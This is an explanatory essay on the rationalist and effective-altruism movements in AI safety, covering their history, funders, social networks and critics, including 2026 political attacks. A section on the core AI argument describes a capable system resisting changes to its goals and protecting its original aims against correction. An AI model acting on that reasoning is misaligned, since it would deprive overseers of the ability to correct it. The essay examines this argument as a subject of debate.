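# Rationalists and effective altruists in AI safety: social structure, funders and critics

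## Who the rationalists and effective altruists are, and how they came to AI

The rationalist community and effective altruism (EA) are overlapping movements whose members wrote much of the early literature on catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The rationalists, who try to reason with fewer biases, formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). Effective altruism began in Oxford around 2009, and its members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. The two movements have shared people and conferences for most of their history, and outsiders often take them for one. The rationalists became interested in AI before effective altruists did, and by a different route.

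### From the Extropians to LessWrong

This history starts with the Extropians, followers of the philosopher Max More. In the 1990s they expected technology to let people live indefinitely, and they discussed the prospect on an email list. A cover story in The Observer (1995) described their mixture of libertarian economics, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and science fiction. It also described Extropian T-shirts, a special handshake and new names (More's original surname was O'Connor). Participants included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who had dropped out of high school.

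Yudkowsky later ran his own mailing list, SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), on superintelligent AI and related subjects. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. That July, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The "singularity" is a point at which machines smarter than people cause change too fast to foresee, and the founders were in favour of it. The organisation, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, gives its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI".

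Within three years Yudkowsky had changed his mind. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled looking back in late 2002 at designs he had proposed in 1997 and realizing that the risk he had been willing to take would have killed him. Until then he had believed that the singularity, if humanity lived to see it, would be too intelligent to go wrong. The institute turned to giving a superintelligent machine goals compatible with human ones, a problem now called alignment. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder in effective altruism, understood the institute's work over the following years to be mostly public writing, talking to intellectuals and helping to run the Singularity Summit conference. The institute made technical research its main focus only in 2013.

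Yudkowsky turned to blogging because he wanted more people who could do AI safety research. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he often lost patience on SL4 with people who could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. He then withdrew to do research alone, made less progress than he had hoped, and decided to teach rationality until there was a culture that could supply AI safety researchers. He taught it on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with him and Hanson as its main writers. In February 2009 his posts, known as the Sequences, became the starting point for LessWrong, a forum open to other writers, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

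LessWrong was busiest between 2011 and 2013, with more than 15,000 page views on its best days. Its members then dispersed. The Center for Applied Rationality, which split off from the Singularity Institute in 2012, taught reasoning techniques at workshops in Berkeley. Prominent writers left for their own blogs, the best known of which is Slate Star Codex, launched in February 2013 by a psychiatrist with the pen name Scott Alexander. By 2015 and 2016 the forum was so quiet that some people pronounced it dead (Bloom 2019, *A brief history of LessWrong*). A new team took it over in 2017.

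Yudkowsky, the rationalists' founder and main teacher, had reached his conclusion about AI before he wrote the Sequences, his essays on rationality. He wrote them partly so that others could follow his reasoning to the same conclusion, though many readers came only to learn about rationality.

### The argument about AI

The argument they found there begins with the observation that people dominate other species whenever their interests conflict. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* attributes this to people's greater intelligence, meaning their ability to reach goals of any kind. Nothing known about physics makes the human brain the upper limit on intelligence. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and electronic circuits switch millions of times faster. A machine that was good at designing machines might also improve itself, a possibility the mathematician I.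 J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Such a machine could do great harm without malice if its goal left out most of what people care about. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the study of existential risk, quote a 2002 example from Bostrom in which people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Its makers could not rely on correcting it later, because a capable system would have a reason to protect the goals it started with. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not now want people to die. If all of this holds, the makers have to get the goals right the first time.

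The Sequences had prepared their readers for this. The posts covered scope insensitivity, the habit of caring about as much for two thousand victims as for two hundred thousand, and expected utility, which weighs each outcome by its probability. Yudkowsky thought people needed these ideas before they could see why a strange-sounding danger might deserve more of their effort than a familiar one. But because he taught both the method and the conclusion he had reached by it, his readers' agreement is weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

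Every step is open to dispute. Machines with the required ability may be far off, or may arrive gradually enough for people to find and fix bad goals in weaker systems. In the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 post, one reader objected that anyone who tries to solve the safety problem without a concrete design will probably miss important things, and will take so long that somebody else builds the first powerful system. Another reader replied that getting there faster was pointless without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome. People who worry about AI are still divided in roughly this way between those who want to study the most capable systems by helping to build them and those who want everyone to stop.

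### From charity to the far future

Effective altruism began with a focus on poverty. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued in 1972 that people who can prevent extreme suffering with little sacrifice are obliged to do so, just as they would be obliged to wade into a pond to save a drowning child. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, acted on this argument. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, Ord estimated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so a professor who kept living like a student could pay for about 42,000 cures over a lifetime. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 64 people joined in the first year. In the United States, two former finance workers, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had already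 set up GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities worked.

In February 2011, MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their work. Later that year the Oxford groups needed an umbrella legal entity to hire staff, and 17 people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. They did not intend to use the name much in public. A contributor to the wiki attached to SL4 had already used the phrase "effective altruism" in January 2003, arguing that $1,000 would do more good if donated to singularity work than to an AIDS foundation, and Yudkowsky had written of an "effective altruist" in 2007. The two movements were meeting in person by 2013, when staff from GiveWell, Giving What We Can, the Center for Applied Rationality and MIRI attended the first EA Summit, a seven-day event in the San Francisco Bay Area.

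Two ideas led effective altruists from fighting malaria to working on AI. The first is *existential risk*, which Bostrom defined in 2002 as a risk that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would therefore count, as well as extinction. The second is *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people could live in it. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasts another ten million years, some 500 trillion people may yet be born. On that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 500 million lives, far more than any malaria programme could.

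Effective altruists chose among existential risks with the same test they apply to any cause: how important it is, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is, meaning how much extra effort would help. Nuclear war and climate change are important, but governments and large charities already work on them. Hardly anyone was working on how to control a superintelligent machine, so one more researcher or another million dollars might make a large difference. As Beard and Torres point out, an effective altruist could put AI first for these reasons without thinking it the most likely cause of a global catastrophe.

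This reasoning depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody has measured. Many philosophers also deny that people who may never exist have claims comparable to those of people alive now, and some see the enormous numbers these calculations produce as a sign that the method is flawed. The case for AI work does not strictly need longtermism, however, because someone who expects dangerous systems within a few decades can support the work on the grounds that those systems might kill people already born. A problem also becomes less neglected as people respond to it, and AI safety now attracts far more workers and money than when effective altruists first applied the test.

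The effective altruism movement turned toward AI and other long-term causes less abruptly than the usual story suggests. Of the 813 self-described members who answered the first EA survey in 2014, 71% supported work on global poverty, but 54% already supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (they could choose several causes). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that year and drew more members to AI. In 2019, 22% said they had moved to long-term causes from something else since joining. According to the EA Forum, the change in members' opinions was slight, and 34.3% of EA funding went to longtermism and existential risk in 2022.

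### AI safety, AI ethics and the profession of 2026

*AI safety*, in the sense that grew out of these two movements, is research and policy work meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its original concern was existential risk. *AI ethics* is research on the harms of present systems, such as bias, surveillance and unfair treatment, and it has its own conferences and history. Both fields gained institutions at about the same time. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists among the new research groups the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group founded in August 2016, and the AI Now Institute, which was founded in November 2017 and studies social effects. It also records two meetings that brought AI researchers into the discussion, in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Several thousand researchers signed the principles that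 came out of the second meeting.

"AI safety" also has an older, wider sense. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data that can make systems fail. They argue that this work continues ordinary safety engineering, and that equating AI safety with existential risk excludes the people who do it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical paper on the field's treatment of race, describes an insular movement that developed mainly outside universities and has its own vocabulary and overlapping funders. Both descriptions can be accurate because they are of different people. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched academic databases and left out LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the movement's discussion takes place.

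By late 2026 the narrower field had become a profession. By 80,000 Hours' count, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. Universities, companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute employ them. Two training organisations expected about 2,000 research fellows to go through the field's programmes in 2026. Many effective altruists have gone to work at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MIRI, which set out to hasten smarter-than-human AI, now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in September, in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, that "effective altruism" has become a term of abuse among Trump administration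 officials.

### Readers, members and employees

People who talk about "the rationalists" or "the EAs" in AI often don't distinguish between readers of the blogs, active members of the communities, and people whose job is AI safety. Many people belong to only one of these groups.

Some people read the rationalists without joining them. In *Rat Traps*, the essayist Sheon Han describes finding the rationalist blogs in 2015, working through the Sequences and following several writers for years, but never going to a meetup or joining the community on LessWrong. Most active members don't work in AI safety. One estimate put the EA community at between 4,700 and 10,000 people in 2019, and the whole field of AI safety had employed only a few dozen two years earlier, so nearly all of them must have been doing something else. A doctor can belong to the EA community by signing the Giving What We Can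 pledge and sending a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity every year, without ever opening LessWrong. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that some researchers who work on making AI systems safe share neither the philosophy of these movements nor their fear of extinction. An engineer who tests whether an image classifier still works on damaged pictures may be one of them.

Venkatesh Rao, who has blogged alongside the rationalists for nearly twenty years, thinks such sorting misses the point. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) writes as a friend of many insiders but has never accepted their founding ideas. He calls the whole landscape of philanthropy, blogs, research institutes and parts of the AI industry the "EA formation". In his view, membership matters little because it is not formal, and the важ test is whether the movement's ideas and methods have shaped a person's thinking. Rao has a point about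 influence, since Han noticed that words such as "updating" and "Bayesian" had spread from the blogs through Silicon Valley to people who may never have heard of LessWrong. But a category that includes everyone the ideas have influenced has no clear boundary, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against a claim about it. Findings about the politics or education of the readers who answer blog surveys may be quite wrong about the employees on payrolls, and vice versa.

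## What the critics claim, and what would test it

Critics attack the rationalists and effective altruists from the left, from the right and from inside Silicon Valley, and much of what they say is too vague to test. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026). Torres may have good reasons for the phrase, but no survey or grant record could show it to be false. But five complaints recur, and each implies something that researchers could look for.

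### Five claims

The *demographic claim* is that the communities come from a narrow, advantaged group, and that this shapes which risks they see. In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro argue that a field that pictures "humanity" as white and wealthy will recognise a catastrophe only if it could also reach white and wealthy people, and will treat other harms as mere bias. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, and stated in advance which results would count against their argument. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, about 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the papers on AI ethics. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

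Part of this follows from the definitions, since the sorting rules put most work on social bias under ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, and they checked separately how 254 papers about race described racial harm. Only three used the vocabulary of safety. But they read abstracts and did not look at the researchers' backgrounds, so their result shows a narrow research agenda without showing that those backgrounds produced it. Many of the researchers may also have nothing to do with LessWrong or effective altruism, since only 28 of the safety papers were about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception by AI systems or keeping control of them. A better test would ask whether people who do the same job but come from different backgrounds rank the risks differently. If they don't, the make-up of the group probably doesn't set its priorities.

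The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office for part of 2022, made a related criticism that does not depend on anyone's background. In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, they argued that a purely technical programme could not deal with the dangers of advanced AI, because those dangers also depend on the society that uses it. They pointed out that AI companies were funding safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harms from existing products.

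The *funding claim* is that a few wealthy donors decide what the field studies and what policy it promotes. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that although the movement talks about widening the circle of moral concern, following the money shows that the circle "increasingly ends at other effective altruists". From the right, Sankar's *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026) describes "overlapping institutions and fortunes" paying for a struggle over who controls the future. The strongest version of the claim is that donors shape the field without giving orders, because people who need grants propose what they expect donors to like, and projects based on other assumptions never get started. Grant records would support this if one or two donors supplied most of the money, if research topics shifted after those donors changed their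 minds, and if grantees who contradicted them lost their funding. The claim would be weaker if researchers funded by governments or universities had independently chosen the same questions.

The *practice claim* is that people who warn of catastrophe lack experience building AI and argue less well as a result. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave the best-known version in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He called the worry string theory for programmers, because it is fun to think about but can't be tested by experiment. He said the AI that worked came from training fairly simple neural networks on enormous amounts of data, not from programs that rewrote themselves. Rao similarly criticizes the movement's reasoning as abstract and "low-empiricism".

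The critics' point about experiment is out of date. Silva and Oduro's sample includes 25 papers on deceptive behaviour or on tests for dangerous capabilities, even with very narrow categories. The critics also claim that the people giving the warnings have not built AI systems, and that their arguments suffer for it. Career records can test the first claim, but the second is harder to establish. Testing it would require knowing whether experienced engineers find the same arguments unconvincing, and whether past predictions failed at points where an engineer would have known better.

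Rao also gives the most interesting form of the *insularity claim*, that the communities mostly read, hire, fund and check one another. In Rao's view, their members are good at quantifying their doubts but have trouble questioning the framework they use to do so. A member may readily move from 80% to 60% confidence in a forecast, but find it much harder to admit that people from another discipline, culture or moral tradition see something the framework cannot represent. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, adds that members' friendships, funding and love affairs are tied to the same institutions that now ask for the public's trust.

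Researchers can measure some of this by mapping who cites, employs and reviews whom, and Ahmed and colleagues have studied AI safety as an epistemic community, a network with shared beliefs and standards of evidence. Most specialists mainly read one another, so a fair test would compare AI safety with other young fields. Cases where an outsider's criticism made members give up a basic premise would be more telling. Yudkowsky stopped believing that a superintelligence was bound to be good, but that doesn't really answer Rao, because he changed his mind through his own reasoning.

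The *industry-ties claim* is that the communities are too close to AI companies, through jobs and shares, to oppose them. Williams (2026) argues this in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* and wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that the company's IPO in November made billionaires and multimillionaires of employees who are effective altruists or at least sympathetic to the movement. People also move between the movement's institutions and the company. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the field, after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

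One piece of evidence against the claim is a statement on the risks Anthropic was taking, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the day before the flotation. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the centre's own newsletter. One hostile statement does not settle much, since the claim concerns people with something to lose. If the claim is right, shareholders and employees will oppose the companies less often than otherwise similar people who have no stake. *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser, 2026) proposes a test of sincerity that would help, which is whether people who say they expect a catastrophe will give up some of their preferred policies to prevent it.

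### The TESCREAL genealogy

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres, combines several of these complaints into a historical argument. The acronym covers transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading through space and remaking it with technology), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they say form one tradition. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, as they test a bridge, but can't test whether an "artificial general intelligence" is safe, because nobody can say what it must do or under what conditions. They say many organisations still take it for granted that they should build one because the goal grew out of these seven ideologies, which they trace to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. In their view, eugenicist attitudes to race, class and disability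 have survived in this tradition, and the resulting systems harm the same groups that the eugenicists despised.

Some of the critics' genealogy is sound. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Participants themselves describe how the Extropians' mailing list led to SL4 and then LessWrong. Other links are weaker. Effective altruism came out of Singer's argument about famine and a calculation about curing blindness, and it had members and money before it had much interest in AI.

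The worry about AI also has sources outside the bundle. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) traces it partly to transhumanism but also to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more efficient. The study of existential risk later drew on several traditions too. A history by Torres and the philosopher Simon Beard distinguishes a transhumanist wave, a longtermist wave and a more recent one that drew on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy.

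In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), the sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that the movements in the acronym have had very different politics, some of them socialist, and that lumping them together resembles a conspiracy theory. Hughes is a transhumanist and has an obvious stake in the matter, but the objection is a good one. Shared mailing lists and donors show that people knew each other, but it takes separate evidence to show that they held the same beliefs and acted on them.

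People inside the bundle also want opposite things. MIRI wants everyone to stop building advanced AI, and Anthropic builds it. Gebru and Torres answer, in Silva and Oduro's summary, that the promise of utopia and the threat of apocalypse belong to one story, and that fear of the apocalypse drives believers to build the technology before anyone else does. That may well describe the founders of some frontier labs. But if building AI and campaigning against it both confirm the theory, it is hard to see what could count against it. A testable version would predict that the fear of extinction is concentrated among people who hold the other beliefs in the bundle. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, are hard for that version to explain, because both began warning publicly about extinction in 2023 after long careers in ordinary machine learning.

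### The attacks from Washington

In September 2026 some people in the US government became hostile to effective altruism. Early that month Jacob Coxon, who had helped train large models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of attention that followed, which grew when the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown.

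The administration responded by attacking the movement, and *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collected the remarks. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of its research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Donald Trump's AI czar, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups linked to effective altruism, whose regulations could handicap the United States against its competitors. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

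Nolan and Forlini also quote an older attack by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, from a post dated 27 February. *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) reproduces the post in full. Hegseth had demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. When the company insisted on limits, he accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong-arm" the military. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had broken the law by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes a CNN report that Lin found "unlawful retaliation" in violation of the First Amendment. A related case was still before an appeals court in Washington in September.

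Hegseth's post also mocked Anthropic's "defective altruism". *Defective Altruism* (2022), in the socialist magazine Current Affairs, had made the same pun four years earlier, but it objected that the philosophy "offers nothing to movements for global justice". Critics on the left mostly think that effective altruists are too comfortable with wealth and corporate power and neglect people whom AI already harms. Officials on the right think that effective altruists obstruct American companies and the American military. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, obtained a memo by a Trump political adviser that was circulating in the White House. It accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Socialist critics might share the objection about future people, but probably not the one about foreigners.

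The two sides also want opposite remedies. Sacks objects that effective altruists would regulate AI companies too strictly, while Williams says they are too close to the companies to stop them. Both could be right about different people, but not about what the same organisation does in a given year, so it helps to ask for names and dates.

Michael also made an argument about the danger itself. Yang Chen (2026) reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that, at a defence conference on 10 September, Michael called the worry about AI a "doom loop" caused by fear of change. He said that markets, cooperation within the industry and work with government could limit the harm from AI. Someone could use evidence to dispute that argument. The memo's remarks about shrimp have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

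### When it matters who is speaking

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression. Researchers now use both to measure racial bias in software, and Galton's opinions don't make them work any worse. So even if Gebru and Torres were right about every link in their genealogy, it would not follow that AI is safe or that the arguments about extinction fail.

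Duncan nevertheless writes that to judge how serious the warning is, "we need to understand the people who are making it". Cegłowski had defended the same approach in his talk. If visitors in robes and beads came to your door with an argument about the arrival of a UFO, he argued, you would be sensible not to join them even if you couldn't find the flaw in it after an hour. People can build a persuasive case for almost anything, and you have seen groups like this before.

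Cegłowski's example works because the listener cannot check the evidence about the UFO and has to rely on the visitors' testimony. Where a claim comes from matters whenever we rely on testimony, because the speaker's honesty, competence and interests are then part of the evidence. It also matters when funders choose the questions. Every paper in a field may be correct while the field as a whole gives a lopsided picture, because nobody funded work on the other questions.

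The last case, in which a group selects for belief, is less obvious, and a little arithmetic makes it clearer. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. She asks a randomly chosen AI researcher, who turns out to be worried. If 60% of researchers would worry in a world where the danger is real, and 20% in a world where it isn't, the answer is three times as likely in the first world. Her odds triple to 3 to 9, and her belief rises to 25%. Now suppose that she asks someone at an institute that hires only people who are already worried. The answer would be the same in either world, so her belief should stay at 10%, however many of the staff she asks. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

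Take one step from the argument about AI, that a capable system would resist attempts to change its goals. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A system that pursues a goal will usually get less of it if people change the goal.
2. A system capable enough to foresee this therefore has a reason to prevent the change.
3. Developers will build systems that pursue goals in this way and are capable enough to act on that reason.
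4. The chance that this ends in human extinction within ten years is above 10%.

Anyone can check the step from 1 to 2 by thinking it through, whether it was written by a professor, a self-taught blogger or an Anthropic employee. Point 3 depends on experiments that anyone could in principle repeat, but most readers will rely on reports, so it is fair to ask who ran the experiments, who paid for them, and whether null results were also published. Point 4 is close to the personal odds that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave after Coxon resigned. There is no calculation behind such a number that an outsider could check line by line. A reader who adopts it is trusting Hubinger's judgement, so has good reason to ask how Hubinger came to hold that job and that view.

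Cynics often say that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, distract from present harms or get regulations that shut out smaller rivals. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. That is strong evidence against the marketing explanation. But it also means that Amodei did not learn of the danger by running an AI company, and that his warning now is less independent of Yudkowsky's than it might look.

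Goertzel (2026) says much the same of Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, describing him as worried about AI long before he joined either lab. If so, his resignation is weaker evidence about what goes on inside the labs than it would be if he had suddenly become worried while working there. He did leave two months before his shares vested, which is good evidence that he means what he says, though not that he is right.

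Selection also works in the other direction. A person who thinks AI may kill everyone has a reason not to build it, so the engineers who stay in the industry may be less worried than equally knowledgeable engineers who left. The critics also have interests at stake. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks as having extensive investments in AI. Shyam Sankar, who compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, is an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) announces an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and asks for funders. These interests do not show that the critics are wrong, just as Anthropic's share price does not show that Amodei is wrong.

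### Too far from engineering, or too close to the companies?

Some critics make the practice claim and the industry-ties claim together. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines that the United States had handled small drones the way it handles AI. The country sidelines the aviation engineers who study how drones hit passenger jets, and pays recent graduates and bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people. These "Drone Safety Researchers" live in the same group houses as employees of the drone companies they are meant to check. The joke assumes that worries about AI are as absurd as the dogs, which is the point in dispute. The two complaints are consistent, though, because a person can socialize with a company's employees without knowing how its product works.

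Each claim fits some years and people much better than others. When Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences, he was not training neural networks and there were no frontier labs for him to be close to, so for that period the practice claim has a good deal of force and the industry-ties claim has almost none. By 2017 Amodei and Paul Christiano made up OpenAI's safety team and were doing technical research, so the reverse is true of them. It is also true of Coxon, who knows how the systems are made because he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a large model acquires most of its abilities.

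Both complaints can apply to the same person at the same time. A philosopher who joins a frontier lab to write down how its model should behave may have a salary and shares there without ever having trained a model. Carlsmith's move in 2025 roughly fits this description, although shaping Claude's character is also a way of building it. The complaints conflict only if a critic says that the same people know nothing about building advanced AI and are building it.

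It is also hard to find AI safety researchers with both experience and independence, because only a few companies train the most capable models and the obvious way to learn how is to work for one of them. Critics who reject outsiders for lacking knowledge and insiders for owning shares rule out nearly everyone. Former employees are the most promising sources because they have seen the work and no longer depend on the salary, though they have friends in the industry and may have grudges against it. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander writes that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

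### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most common complaint from people in AI ethics is that the focus on extinction takes attention away from harms that are already happening. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that human survival looks like a neutral goal because nobody opposes it, and that the huge hypothetical numbers distract from immediate damage that is harder to quantify. Some advocates have made statements that support the complaint. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and said that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

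Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms. Their *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but did not change their worry about present harms such as bias. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

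This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that people can only worry so much and that worrying about extinction leaves less worry for other problems. But people can easily worry about two things when a survey asks about both, whereas legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. The participants also read only a few headlines, which is not much like hearing about extinction for several years, and they were members of the public rather than officials or editors.

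Silva and Oduro's figures on research papers point the same way as the experiment, although they interpret them more pessimistically. AI safety grew from 0.5% of the papers at their ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and overtook ethics. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, but because the conferences were growing, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. The number of papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69. So safety did not shrink the field of ethics overall. The share of ethics papers did fall at the machine-learning and language conferences, to 4.2% in 2025, and nobody knows how much ethics would have grown if safety had not competed with it for students and reviewers.

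The charge looks most plausible in policy. Wang compares what safe AI means in two American documents. In the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), it meant that independent auditors should check systems for failures and discrimination. In California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, it mainly meant preventing mass casualties and very large financial losses. A system could pass either test and fail the other. Kamala Harris, then vice-president, made the conflict explicit during Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. When an abusive partner threatens a woman with deepfake pictures, she asked, "is that not existential for her?" It isn't in Bostrom's sense of the word, but Harris was asking whose harm governments should act on.

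The frontier labs' safety frameworks set out what would make them hold back a model. They cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, but Silva and Oduro found that most have no trigger for discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. This is a real gap in what the companies have promised. Showing that distraction by extinction risk caused it would require evidence that the companies would have made promises about discrimination if nobody had been talking about extinction.

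## How the communities work: fieldwork, interviews and publication networks

The claim that these communities are insular is partly about where members publish, whom they live with and how they hear about jobs. Most of the evidence comes from members, because they write at length about their own communities. A few researchers have also interviewed them, and others have counted co-authorships.

### Forums, houses and parties

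Most of the written discussion takes place on LessWrong, the EA Forum and the AI Alignment Forum. Anyone can register on the first two. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the writer receives the points as "karma". Votes from users with high karma count for more, so established members have more influence than newcomers over what others see. On comments, readers can also vote separately on whether they agree, which lets them reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject.

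The Alignment Forum is harder to join. Candidates have to gain "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong. The moderators don't consider a professional job in alignment sufficient, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. A professor of machine learning may therefore have more trouble joining than an amateur who has been posting for years.

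Members also tend to have read the same books. The researcher Shazeda Ahmed, interviewed in episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*, described a canon that includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Many prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, with bringing them into the field. People who share this reading can talk in shorthand. Someone's "p(doom)" is the probability they give to an AI catastrophe, and to "update" is to change a belief in response to new evidence.

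Readers of LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten hold meetups in many cities, but the San Francisco Bay Area is the social centre. Many members in Berkeley share group houses, which makes rent affordable and lets them live with people who have the same interests. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, also runs Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley where members hold conferences, workshops and residential programmes. Effective altruists meet at EA Global conferences, which admit people by application. People also meet at private parties, where some of the most useful conversations happen.

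Transformer reports that it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier lab. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, illustrates how these ties overlap. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has hired people from frontier labs, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Most people who spoke to Transformer thought researchers handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

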